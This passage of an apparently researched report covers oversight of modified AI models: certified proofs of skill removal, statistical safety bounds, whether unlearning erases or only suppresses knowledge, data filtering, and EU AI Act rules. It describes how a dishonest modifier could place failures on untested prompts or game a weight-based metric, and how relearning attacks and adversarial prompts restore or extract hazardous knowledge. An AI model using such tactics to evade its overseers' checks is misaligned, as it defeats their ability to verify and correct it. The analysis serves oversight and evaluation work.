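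The tester in the example tries 40,401 inputs on a 201 by 201 grid, with neighbouring points 0.002 apart. The surviving band is 0.0006 wide and lies between two columns of the grid. With β at 1,000, the tent is 0.6 high, so the output is −0.3 at every tested input and reaches +0.3 in the middle of the band. A finer grid wouldn't solve the problem, because a narrower tent would fit between its points.

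Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help either. Any tester that does this and approves a sound edit after finitely many inputs will also approve an unsound one. Suppose we add to the sound edit a tent that is zero at every input the tester tried. The new network gives the same outputs at those inputs, so the tester chooses the same inputs again and approves the new edit too.

The theorem covers tests that are finite, deterministic and black-box, which means that the tester tries a limited number of inputs, chooses them without randomness and sees only outputs. It does not cover tests that draw inputs at random. In the example, the band where the skill survives takes up 0.15 per cent of the region where it should be gone. The 300 random inputs missed this band, and the chance of that was 64 per cent. With 3,000 inputs, it would have been about 1 per cent. The theorem also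 does not cover examining the weights, and someone who did so might notice the odd settings of the three neurons.

The proof also assumes inputs that vary continuously, whereas a language model accepts only a finite number of prompts of a given length. Testing all of them is possible in principle but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts.

Such gaps can arise without anyone planting them. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 small networks with four or five inputs in the ordinary way, then edited them. In three cases, the edit passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as a check that skill B was intact, although skill A survived in part of the input space. Another 160 networks with two or three inputs produced no such case. None of two million random inputs landed in the surviving pockets, which puts their size at no more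 than about 1.5 millionths of the input space. An attacker might find one by searching, even though an ordinary user would almost never reach one by chance.

### Proving that a skill is gone

Uddin and colleagues found these pockets with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once. They use it to issue certificates for edits. A certificate of removal is a proof that

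first output ≤ 0 for every input in region R

and a certificate of preservation is a similar proof that skill B still gives the right answers in its own regions.

To prove that the edit removed the skill, the solver searches for an input in R that makes the output positive. It treats every weight as an exact fraction and considers every combination of neurons being on or off, each of which gives a set of linear inequalities. If none of these sets has a solution, the skill is gone for all of the infinitely many inputs in R. Otherwise, any solution is an input on which the skill remains.

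The certified radius is the largest distance by which the region R can grow in every direction before the claim fails. The solver finds it by repeatedly halving an interval. In one toy network, the claim that skill B fires when the second input is between 0.6 and 1 has a radius of 0.0996, so it holds down to about 0.5004. The radius could hardly be larger, because the rule for skill B changes at 0.5.

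Even with such a proof, the output may still depend on the forbidden input. Uddin and colleagues measure this dependence by comparing two copies of the edited network on inputs that differ only in the forbidden feature and finding the largest possible difference in output. In a network with separate neurons for the two skills, the edit reduced this difference from 22 to less than 0.001. In a network that mixed the skills, the difference fell only from 63 to 10, although the proof of removal succeeded there too.

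The number of combinations grows exponentially, so exact proofs soon become too slow. The solver could handle a simplified transformer that represents each token with eight numbers, and the proof covered every possible sequence of six tokens. With 12 numbers per token and some noise, a single query exceeded the five-minute limit.

Standard transformers also use operations that this solver can't represent. For these models, the researchers used bound propagation, which works through the model layer by layer to compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on its output. Any claim it proves is true, though it may fail to prove some true claims. On a two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per token, it certified removal up to a radius of 0.0091. The best attack broke the claim at 0.03, so the largest radius at which the claim holds is between the two. This model had no separate set of components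 for skill A that they could cut, so they blocked attention at certain positions instead.

### Cutting a component or steering

The certificates also let us compare how much different kinds of edit weaken a skill that should survive. In the toy network with separate neurons, cutting the neurons for skill A left skill B's radius at 0.0996. Steering with the usual kind of vector reduced the radius to 0.0908 at dose 4 and 0.0656 at dose 16, and at higher doses skill B itself failed.

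The reason is simple in a network with one hidden layer. If steering at dose s pushes neuron j by s × vⱼ, and bⱼ is the weight from that neuron to skill B's output, then

change in skill B's output = s × Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ

where the sum covers the neurons that are active for the given input. The formula holds until the dose becomes large enough to switch a neuron on or off. If steering pushes only neurons with no weight to skill B, the change is zero at every dose. Steering confined to skill A's own neurons did in fact leave skill B's radius untouched, so what counts is which neurons an edit reaches.

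Cutting also has side effects when skills share components. In the simplified transformer, cutting reduced skill B's radius from 0.034 to 0.013. Steering did worse, since no dose removed skill A without breaking skill B.

A higher steering dose can restore a skill that a lower dose removed. In an example from Uddin and colleagues, three neurons have constant values of 1, 2 and 3, and skill A's output is the sum of these values weighted by 4, −4 and 2, minus 1. Steering at dose s lowers each neuron's value by s, but never below zero. The output is 1 without steering, −1 at dose 1, 1 again at dose 2, and −1 at dose 3. A developer who proved removal at dose 1 and then doubled the dose would therefore restore the skill.

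### How much of this carries over to real models

These networks are tiny, and the certified regions are small. In the two-layer transformer, replacing one token with another moves the input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore covers slight changes to the numbers that represent a text, but not the replacement of even one token.

Each skill also has an exact definition, such as telling whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harms have no such definition. A proof covers only the skills that someone has named. For example, a proof that an abliterated model no longer refuses requests and can still do arithmetic would not have covered its optimism about Polish stocks.

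Certificates for larger models exist, but they establish less. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) records how much a model's internal values and outputs change on a listed set of prompts, along with hashes of the files, so anyone with those files can repeat the calculation. In one case, Andric scaled the output of an MLP block in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, to a third. According to a simple keyword check, the model then refused three of 12 harmful requests instead of none and still answered the harmless ones. The edit changed the values at that block by up to 4.26 and those at the final layer by up to 42.23.

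An overseer can verify those figures, but she can't learn from them which behaviours changed. Uddin and colleagues point out that the outputs could change a lot without the unwanted skill being removed, or change slightly and still damage something else. Andric also states that the certificates don't cover unseen inputs.

A theorem in the same work could in principle extend the guarantee to all inputs. If εᵢ is the largest error that block i introduces on any input, and Lⱼ is the most by which block j can magnify a difference between two inputs, then

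total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks)

The proof is sound, but Andric's estimates of L for TinyLlama are between about 100,000 and a million per block. If each of the six blocks after block 15 had an L of 100,000, the proof would allow an error of 0.024 at block 15 to grow to 2.4 × 10²⁸. The largest error between the original and a reassembled copy in the experiments was about 2, so the proven limit is too high to be useful to an overseer.

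### Would a statistical guarantee be enough?

One could reply to Uddin and colleagues that overseers seldom need certainty about every input. Regulators approve medicines and aircraft when the probability of harm is small enough, and random tests can estimate such probabilities. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual method. The overseer states a claim such as "at least 99 per cent of responses to prompts of this kind are safe", draws prompts independently from a defined distribution, and computes a confidence interval from the share of safe responses.

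If no random test produces a failure, we can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate with the same reasoning used for Choi and colleagues' repeated training runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard version of this reasoning to a language model's answers. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 tests without a failure show that the rate is below 0.37 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3.7 million tests without a failure.

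If the modifier may be dishonest, the overseer has to draw the test prompts after the modifier has committed to the weights, for instance by publishing a hash of them. Otherwise the modifier can arrange for the failures to occur only on prompts the overseer doesn't test.

The overseer can also mislead herself by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that she fixed the number of tests beforehand. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses intervals that remain valid however often she looks. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, with

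δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

for the n-th test. These shares add up to δ, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most δ. A more refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. The same framework lets a tester concentrate on suspected weak spots, as long as she gives those results less weight, so that the estimate still refers to the original distribution.

All such guarantees depend on that distribution. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it, while swapping some of their internal values between images. The two agreed 98.4 per cent of the time when about a tenth of the values were swapped, and 55.9 per cent when half were. Both figures are correct, but whoever modifies a model would report the higher one if they could choose the distribution.

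The statistical reply is convincing for mistakes that affect ordinary users, provided the prompts resemble real use and the overseer accounts for the number of users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that some models serve hundreds of millions of people. At 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are wrong directions to a lost property office, but not if they are usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

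The reply is much weaker against attackers, because they choose their prompts. An overseer can sample known attacks, but the guarantee then covers only attacks like those. *BEAVER* (2025) used 300 adversarial prompts to test whether five models would reveal addresses from a leaked collection of emails. For every model, it found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of such prompts had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a leak. This is strong evidence against the models, but a good result on the same prompts would have been much weaker evidence for them.

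Proofs can also help reject a model. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers to a single prompt for harmful ones and add up their exact probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer, because any that the search missed would only increase that chance. In their experiments, small random samples contained no harmful answers, while the search usually found some, with total probabilities from about one in a million to less than 10⁻³⁰. Finding even one refutes a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer to that prompt, although a probability of 10⁻³⁰ has no practical importance.

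### What an overseer would need from a proof

For a language model, a useful proof of removal would have to cover rewording as well as slight numerical noise. The certified radius of the two-layer transformer would have to grow more than 300-fold to include even one changed token, and an attacker can change every token. The proof would also have to work for models with billions of weights. Nothing in the present results suggests that either requirement is close to being met.

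The harm would need a definition that a program can apply to any output. *BEAVER* has one, since an output either contains an address from the leaked set or doesn't. A company could also define harm as revealing a particular password, issuing a command that isn't on an approved list, or authorising a payment above a limit. Some networks that don't process language have exact requirements too. The jet classifier's output should hardly change when a particle with almost no energy is added, and its inputs are continuous, as the certificates assume. Certified edits are most likely to become useful first in cases like these.

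No program can decide reliably whether a text would help someone make a nerve agent. Nazeri and colleagues allow a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or human moderators to define such text, but a guarantee then covers whatever these flag, including their mistakes. Even the railway company would have this difficulty with its travel insurance. It could prove exactly that the assistant never prints the product's name, but the assistant could still advise every passenger to ask at the counter about cover for the journey.

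## Is a removed ability erased or only suppressed?

When a developer states that "hazardous knowledge was removed", the evidence is usually that the model no longer answers test questions it used to answer. But the knowledge may only be suppressed, in which case it can come back. In the LACUNA experiments, models that had supposedly forgotten some people's details produced them again after training on other people's details.

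Later training can restore removed knowledge even when the training is unrelated to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, to a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model then did badly on questions about biology relevant to weapons. When they fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A customer who adapts such a model to its own documents could bring the knowledge back without intending to or noticing.

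### Which overseers need erasure

Erasure matters most when other people can change the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters, train it further and pass on copies. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. An overseer who approves an open release also approves whatever strangers can easily make from it. The same applies to approving a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

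Suppression may be enough if the company keeps the weights private, watches for misuse and repeats its tests after every update. For example, a railway assistant's weights can still contain the old address of the lost property office without harming anyone, as long as the assistant gives passengers the new one.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, in which the model matches one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They argue that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, and that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. That standard suits deleted data better than a removed ability. For an ability, it seems more useful to compare the training needed to restore it with the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

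### Relearning as a measurement

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the ability returns. Training on unrelated text shows whether ordinary updates would restore the ability. Training on text from the forget set is a harder test, but it can't distinguish recovery from new learning, because a model that never knew the facts would learn them too.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether knowledge has been erased or only suppressed. They split the forget set into parts of 80 and 20 per cent that share as little information as possible, and make the model unlearn both. Then they train it on the larger part and test it on the smaller. If the model can answer questions about facts that weren't in this training, it probably still had them after unlearning. This works for separate facts but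 not for a skill like multiplication, where practice on some problems helps with all the others. To test a skill, the tester needs to compare the model with one that never had the skill.

How much of the ability returns also depends on training settings such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps). A developer who tries only one rate may pick one at which little returns. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran 500 training steps at each of ten learning rates and reported the highest recovery at each point in training.

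A small recovery can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Two versions that had changed mainly on the forgotten subjects regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Others regained little because unlearning had badly damaged the model's general ability, or because it had changed so little that there was nothing to regain. Relearning tests therefore need to include the scores before the extra training and a measure of general ability.

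### The same answers from different weights

Lee and colleagues showed that a model's good behaviour isn't evidence that an ability has been erased. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two matched almost perfectly. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it.

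They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Before the Korean training, an overseer who could only query the models would have found almost no difference between the two imitators, even though only the earlier one had kept most of what it needed for Korean.

This suggests that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, could make unlearning last. Developers already use it to produce cheaper models. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary method to make a model unlearn Korean, then distilled that model into a freshly initialized one. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that remained in the old weights but no longer showed in those outputs. With each of three unlearning methods, the distilled model relearned Korean far more slowly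 than the original unlearned model. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic.

Starting from random weights costs about as much as training again, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 makes it start from scratch. Lee and colleagues kept β at 0.1 and varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, then distilled until the model had regained at least 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on what it should keep, or had gone through the training data once. Damaging the model more required more computation and slowed its relearning of the removed ability. At the strongest settings, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained without the unwanted data, while using 60 to 80 per cent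 of the computation. Only 0.01 per cent of the training data needed labels.

Korean is much easier to separate from English than weapons biology is from medicine. On a two-billion-parameter model and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the method also slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by about 5 per cent and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, on text equal to 0.015 per cent of the original training data. For the largest models, even 60 per cent of the original training compute would be a lot to use for one removal. A company that was going to distil its model anyway could unlearn first with little extra compute.

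### Directions that relearning restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues looked for a remedy that takes less compute in the model's activations. Activations on the forget set vary a lot along a few directions (the dominant components) and only slightly along many others (the minor components). They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of that change but much less of the change in the minor components.

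For a simplified, linear model of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ²:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 90 per cent of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only 2.3 per cent along the minor one. But 100 times as many steps would bring the minor direction to 90 per cent as well. By this formula, the knowledge is slower to return but still there. Xiao and colleagues also argue that in practice the training signals along minor directions largely cancel out, which could make the protection last longer.

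Their method removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about hacking, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The original eight-billion-parameter model scored 57.6 per cent. The basic method in the table moves the MLP outputs on forget-set text away from their original values. "Gradient filtering" is an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each weight update.

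| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With minor components targeted | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With gradient filtering | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With both | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The basic method passed the ordinary test, but relearning then reversed nearly all of its effect. Targeting minor components did little by itself but helped when combined with gradient filtering. The combination hardly affected general knowledge. In a control, removing the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones left accuracy at 37.6 per cent after relearning, so the choice of directions matters.

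### Predicting lasting removal from the weights

Relearning tests take time, and a tester has to choose the training data and settings. An overseer who has both the original and the unlearned weights might hope to judge from ΔW alone whether a removal will last. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that the distance between the two sets of weights predicts this poorly. Earlier researchers had proposed that distance on the theory that a larger change is harder to reverse. The paper proposed a measure of which weights changed, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG).

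1. Run the original model on 128 passages from the forget set and 128 from the retain set. For each input j to a weight matrix, record the typical size of its activation on the two sets, fⱼ and rⱼ.
2. Give every weight a forget score and a retain score:

   Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × fⱼ / rⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × rⱼ / fⱼ

   (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) A large weight on an input that is much more active on forget-set text gets a high F.
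3. Square every entry of ΔW to get D, which records how much each weight moved.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of D with F and with R, over all the selected layers at once, and subtract:

   FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1. The input to the first has size 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the input to the second has size 1 on the forget set and 4 on the retain set. Then F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). An edit that sets the first weight to zero has D = (1, 0) and a FRAG of 0.94. An edit that sets the second weight to zero has a FRAG of −0.94, even though it changes the weights by the same amount. An edit that changes both weights equally has a FRAG of zero, however large the change.

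The rationale for the measure is that training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input's activation. Later training data that hardly activates an input therefore hardly changes the weights attached to that input, so an edit to those weights survives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker when later training includes forget-set text, which activates those inputs again.

They nevertheless tested FRAG under that harder condition, on 30 unlearned models that had kept their general abilities. The rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance (a perfect predictor would score −1). Six of the models came from the researchers' own unlearning method, which picks weights on the same principle as FRAG. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

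The distance a model's weights move is a poor measure of how much ability has been removed. Chen and colleagues added random noise to every MLP weight of a 14-billion-parameter model, moving it almost as far as their own method had. Accuracy on questions about hacking fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, so the noise had removed almost nothing. FRAG, multiplied by 100, was 0.39 for the noise and 9.20 for their method. Computing FRAG on the one-billion-parameter model took 25 seconds, while the shortest relearning test took about half an hour.

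An overseer should still not approve a model based on this score. It reliably distinguishes edits that change selected weights from edits that change nearly all of them a little, but most unlearning methods are of the second kind. Four such methods all scored 0.007 or less on the same scale, averaged across the two Llama models. The highest-scoring of the four was also the one whose forgotten knowledge returned most, the opposite of what FRAG should predict. Achieving a high score can also reduce a model's general knowledge. The researchers' own method lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's general knowledge score from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent.

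The squaring in step 3 also discards the direction of each change. Doubling a weight and setting it to zero give the same D, so an edit that strengthened the hazardous knowledge could score as well as one that deleted it. FRAG is useful only alongside tests showing that the knowledge no longer appears. A dishonest modifier could also design an edit to score well.

### Useful edits can fade too

Later training can also undo a desirable change. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in several models, fine-tuned the models on other tasks, and checked whether the edits still worked. Across 254 configurations, fine-tuning usually weakened the edits. In one of the worst cases, fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with a low-rank adapter on common-sense reasoning questions reduced the success rate of 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit from 93.23 per cent to 50.45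 per cent.

The share of edits lost in fine-tuning varies widely. The success rate of MEMIT's 1,000 edits to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J fell from 99.10 to 98.74 per cent after full fine-tuning, but to 84.53 per cent after fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter. The success rate can also understate losses, because some edits that failed at first start working after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately count how many of the initially successful edits stop working.

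AlphaEdit's edits faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit writes in directions that other knowledge hardly uses, so nothing in later training protects the edits. That seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who expect edits on rarely used inputs to survive. Both could be right if later training leaves the edited matrix almost unchanged but alters the layers before it, so that the key for the edited fact no longer arrives in the same form. This would weaken an inserted fact, which needs the right key, but would not undo a deletion, because a deleted weight has no effect whatever the input. Consistent with this explanation, fine-tuning only the unedited layers weakened the edits more than fine-tuning every layer.

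An auditor could therefore confirm that the edited matrix still matches the approved version even though the edit no longer works. If the railway company fine-tunes its assistant to sound friendlier, the assistant may start sending passengers to Mill Street again. Approval of an edit should lapse when the model is next updated, unless someone repeats the tests.

### Leaving the data out of training

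The main alternative to removing knowledge is never to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about weapons-related biology out of the training data with a list of keywords and, in some versions, a classifier. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training and did not visibly reduce unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text like the filtered documents, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

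Filtering individual tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

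A model that knows very little about a subject may still learn it quickly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) both measure how many tokens of further training a model needs before it predicts text on the missing subject as well as a model trained on everything. The table includes RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random direction.

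| Study | Treatment | Tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | RMU after training | 13 |
| | Biology articles left out | 85 |
| | Related subjects left out too | 92 |
| | Biology confined to certain weights, then deleted | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion parameters | Medical documents left out | 0.10 |
| | Medical documents left out, then RMU | 0.15 |
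| | Medical tokens left out | 0.23 |
| | Medical documents left out, and medicine suppressed throughout training | 2.09 |

The two studies used different subjects, texts and training settings, so only figures from the same study can be compared. In the first, leaving the data out was six to seven times as effective as unlearning. In the second, adding RMU to filtering helped only slightly. Glarou and Jaggi got a much larger effect by training the model to do worse on medical text once every 50 steps while it was still learning everything else. That model still caught up after 2.09 million tokens, equal to 0.01 per cent of its original training data.

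In a small test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data quickly learned Spanish when the filter missed a little of it. Their method trains certain weights on the unwanted subject, then deletes those weights. Missed examples affected this method less, because unlabelled text on the subject tended to update the same weights. On the Wikipedia data, a model trained this way needed about 6 per cent more computation to learn everything else equally well.

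Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the combinations they tested withstood further training and a helpful passage at the same time. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a study in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering also can't help with a model that has already been trained.

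### Evidence that would justify the word "erased"

No model can be made incapable of learning, so "erased" can't mean that an ability will never return. It could reasonably mean that the ability is no easier to restore than it would be to teach to a similar model that never had it:

relearning ratio = training the unlearned model needs / training the never-taught model needs

A ratio near 1 would justify calling the ability erased. If Shilov and colleagues' model trained without biology articles is used as the never-taught model, the ratio is about 0.15 for RMU and about 1.1 for a method that confines biology to certain weights and deletes them. The developer should report the ratio for several kinds of training data, each at the settings that restore the ability fastest. The developer should also show that the unlearned model has kept its other abilities, because a broken model could score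 well too.

Nobody will train a second copy of a large commercial model without the hazardous data just to make this comparison. The split test that Xiao and colleagues used is a partial substitute, because it needs no second model. A developer could also put harmless invented facts into the original training data and unlearn them together with the hazardous knowledge. The developer would then compare how fast the model relearns those facts with how fast it learns new invented facts of the same kind. If it relearns the old facts faster, the method has only suppressed them, and has probably done the same to the hazardous knowledge.

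A developer without such evidence can still make a narrower claim that an overseer could check, for example that accuracy on a named test stayed below 30 per cent after 300 million tokens of further training on the subject.

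## What regulators ask for when a model is changed

A regulator can enforce a developer's promise that accuracy on a named test will stay below 30 per cent, but few legal rules are that exact. Whichever weights changed, the main questions under the European Union's AI Act are whether the provider planned the change in advance and whether the changed system still meets the Act's requirements.

### Substantial modification

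The Act is strictest about high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Before selling one, its provider (normally the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" after that calls for a new assessment. The definition, in *Article 3*, of the European Commission's online text, has this structure:

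substantial modification = not planned in the initial assessment AND (compliance is affected OR the intended purpose changes)

Suppose a provider fine-tunes its triage system to understand a new hospital's abbreviations, and the system becomes less accurate for elderly patients than the requirements allow. The change is a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't cover it. If the system still meets all the requirements, the same fine-tuning isn't a substantial modification. In principle, changing a single weight could qualify and retraining the whole model might not, since the definition doesn't depend on how many weights change.

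Of the four criteria, predictability matters most here, because a provider that foresaw a change and had it assessed can make it later without repeating the assessment. Words matter more narrowly, in defining the "intended purpose", which is whatever use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the provider describes that purpose broadly, fewer changes could alter it. Confinement is not part of the definition. Outside checks often come late, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The provider is therefore also the first to judge whether its own change was substantial.

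The explanatory text before the Act's articles sets a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. An overseer can nearly always say this of a modified model without testing it, but she would need tests to show that compliance is actually affected. Abliteration made two models more optimistic about Polish stocks, so it is hard to name a weight change that certainly affects only its target. Read literally, the recital would call for a new assessment after almost every unplanned edit to a high-risk system. But the binding text is the article, which requires an actual effect on compliance.

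The recital also exempts systems that keep learning after sale if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. The technical documentation must then describe the planned changes in detail, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. It doesn't have to state how often an update will fail. Choi and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask for this by setting a required level of performance and the largest acceptable share of training runs that miss it.

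Ciaperoni and colleagues read the Act and similar laws as requiring evidence of the causal chain behind a substantial modification, which their transition report would supply. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't require this, because a provider can establish whether a change affected compliance without knowing why.

Providers of high-risk systems don't have to follow these rules yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 delayed them, and it entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards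 weren't ready, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from the think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so providers have a definition of the term but little help in applying it.

### When the customer makes the change

*Article 25* of the European Commission's text makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system already in use its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. The same rule applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. A hospital whose engineers retrain a triage tool on local records, in a way the initial assessment did not plan for, could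 therefore have to carry out its own conformity assessment.

The new provider needs information that only the original provider has. As amended in 2026, the article obliges the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The hospital can then compare its version with the original, which makes the change easier to audit. But the text doesn't specify whether "targeted" access includes the weights, and trade secrets remain protected.

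The original provider, however, owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. If a firm ignores such a statement and turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants, it takes on all the duties of a provider but has no right to the list of known failures. This exemption is fair to the chatbot's maker, which never agreed to that use, but it does not protect the applicants.

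### A third of the original compute

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as legally the same from the start of its main training run, however its own provider later changes it, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging its weights with another version's. The provider must keep the documentation up to date. For the most capable models, which the law calls models "with systemic risk", the provider must also keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model exists.

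Different rules apply when somebody else modifies the model. That person or company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is a test of effects, but the Commission uses computation as the indicator:

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Most modifiers will not reach this threshold, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as high and applicable only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do cross it have to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original was a model with systemic risk, they also take on the duties for that class.

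A rough calculation shows how far away the threshold is. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a model without training it takes about 2. A model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. To edit one fact with ROME, the modifier first collects typical keys from a sample of text, which might be 100 million tokens, and then runs a short search for the new value. The adapter in the table is trained three times over on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and its figure is on the high side, because training an adapter takes less computation than training every weight.

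| Change to the eight-billion-parameter model | Approximate operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact edit, including the collection of keys | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1/150,000 |
| One-fact edit, reusing keys collected earlier | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1/50,000,000 |
| Small adapter | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1/330,000 |
| Training every weight on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1 |

The one-fact edit can take more computation than the adapter, even though the adapter could change the model's behaviour on every subject. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 adapter caused broad misalignment after training on 6,000 examples, and deleting a model's refusal direction takes no training. But training the model on another 5 trillion tokens of harmless text would reach the threshold even if the model behaved much as before. Afdideh and colleagues repeat a legal criticism that the threshold may fail to capture knowledge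 editing and steering, and these figures suggest that such changes will fall below it by a factor of 100,000 or more.

The amount of compute used for a change is also unrelated to whether anyone can understand the change. The one-fact edit comes with an equation for its effect on every other key at that layer, while nobody could give a comparable account of the 5-trillion-token run. The edit falls below the compute line and the run falls above it, but an adapter that nobody can explain also falls below it.

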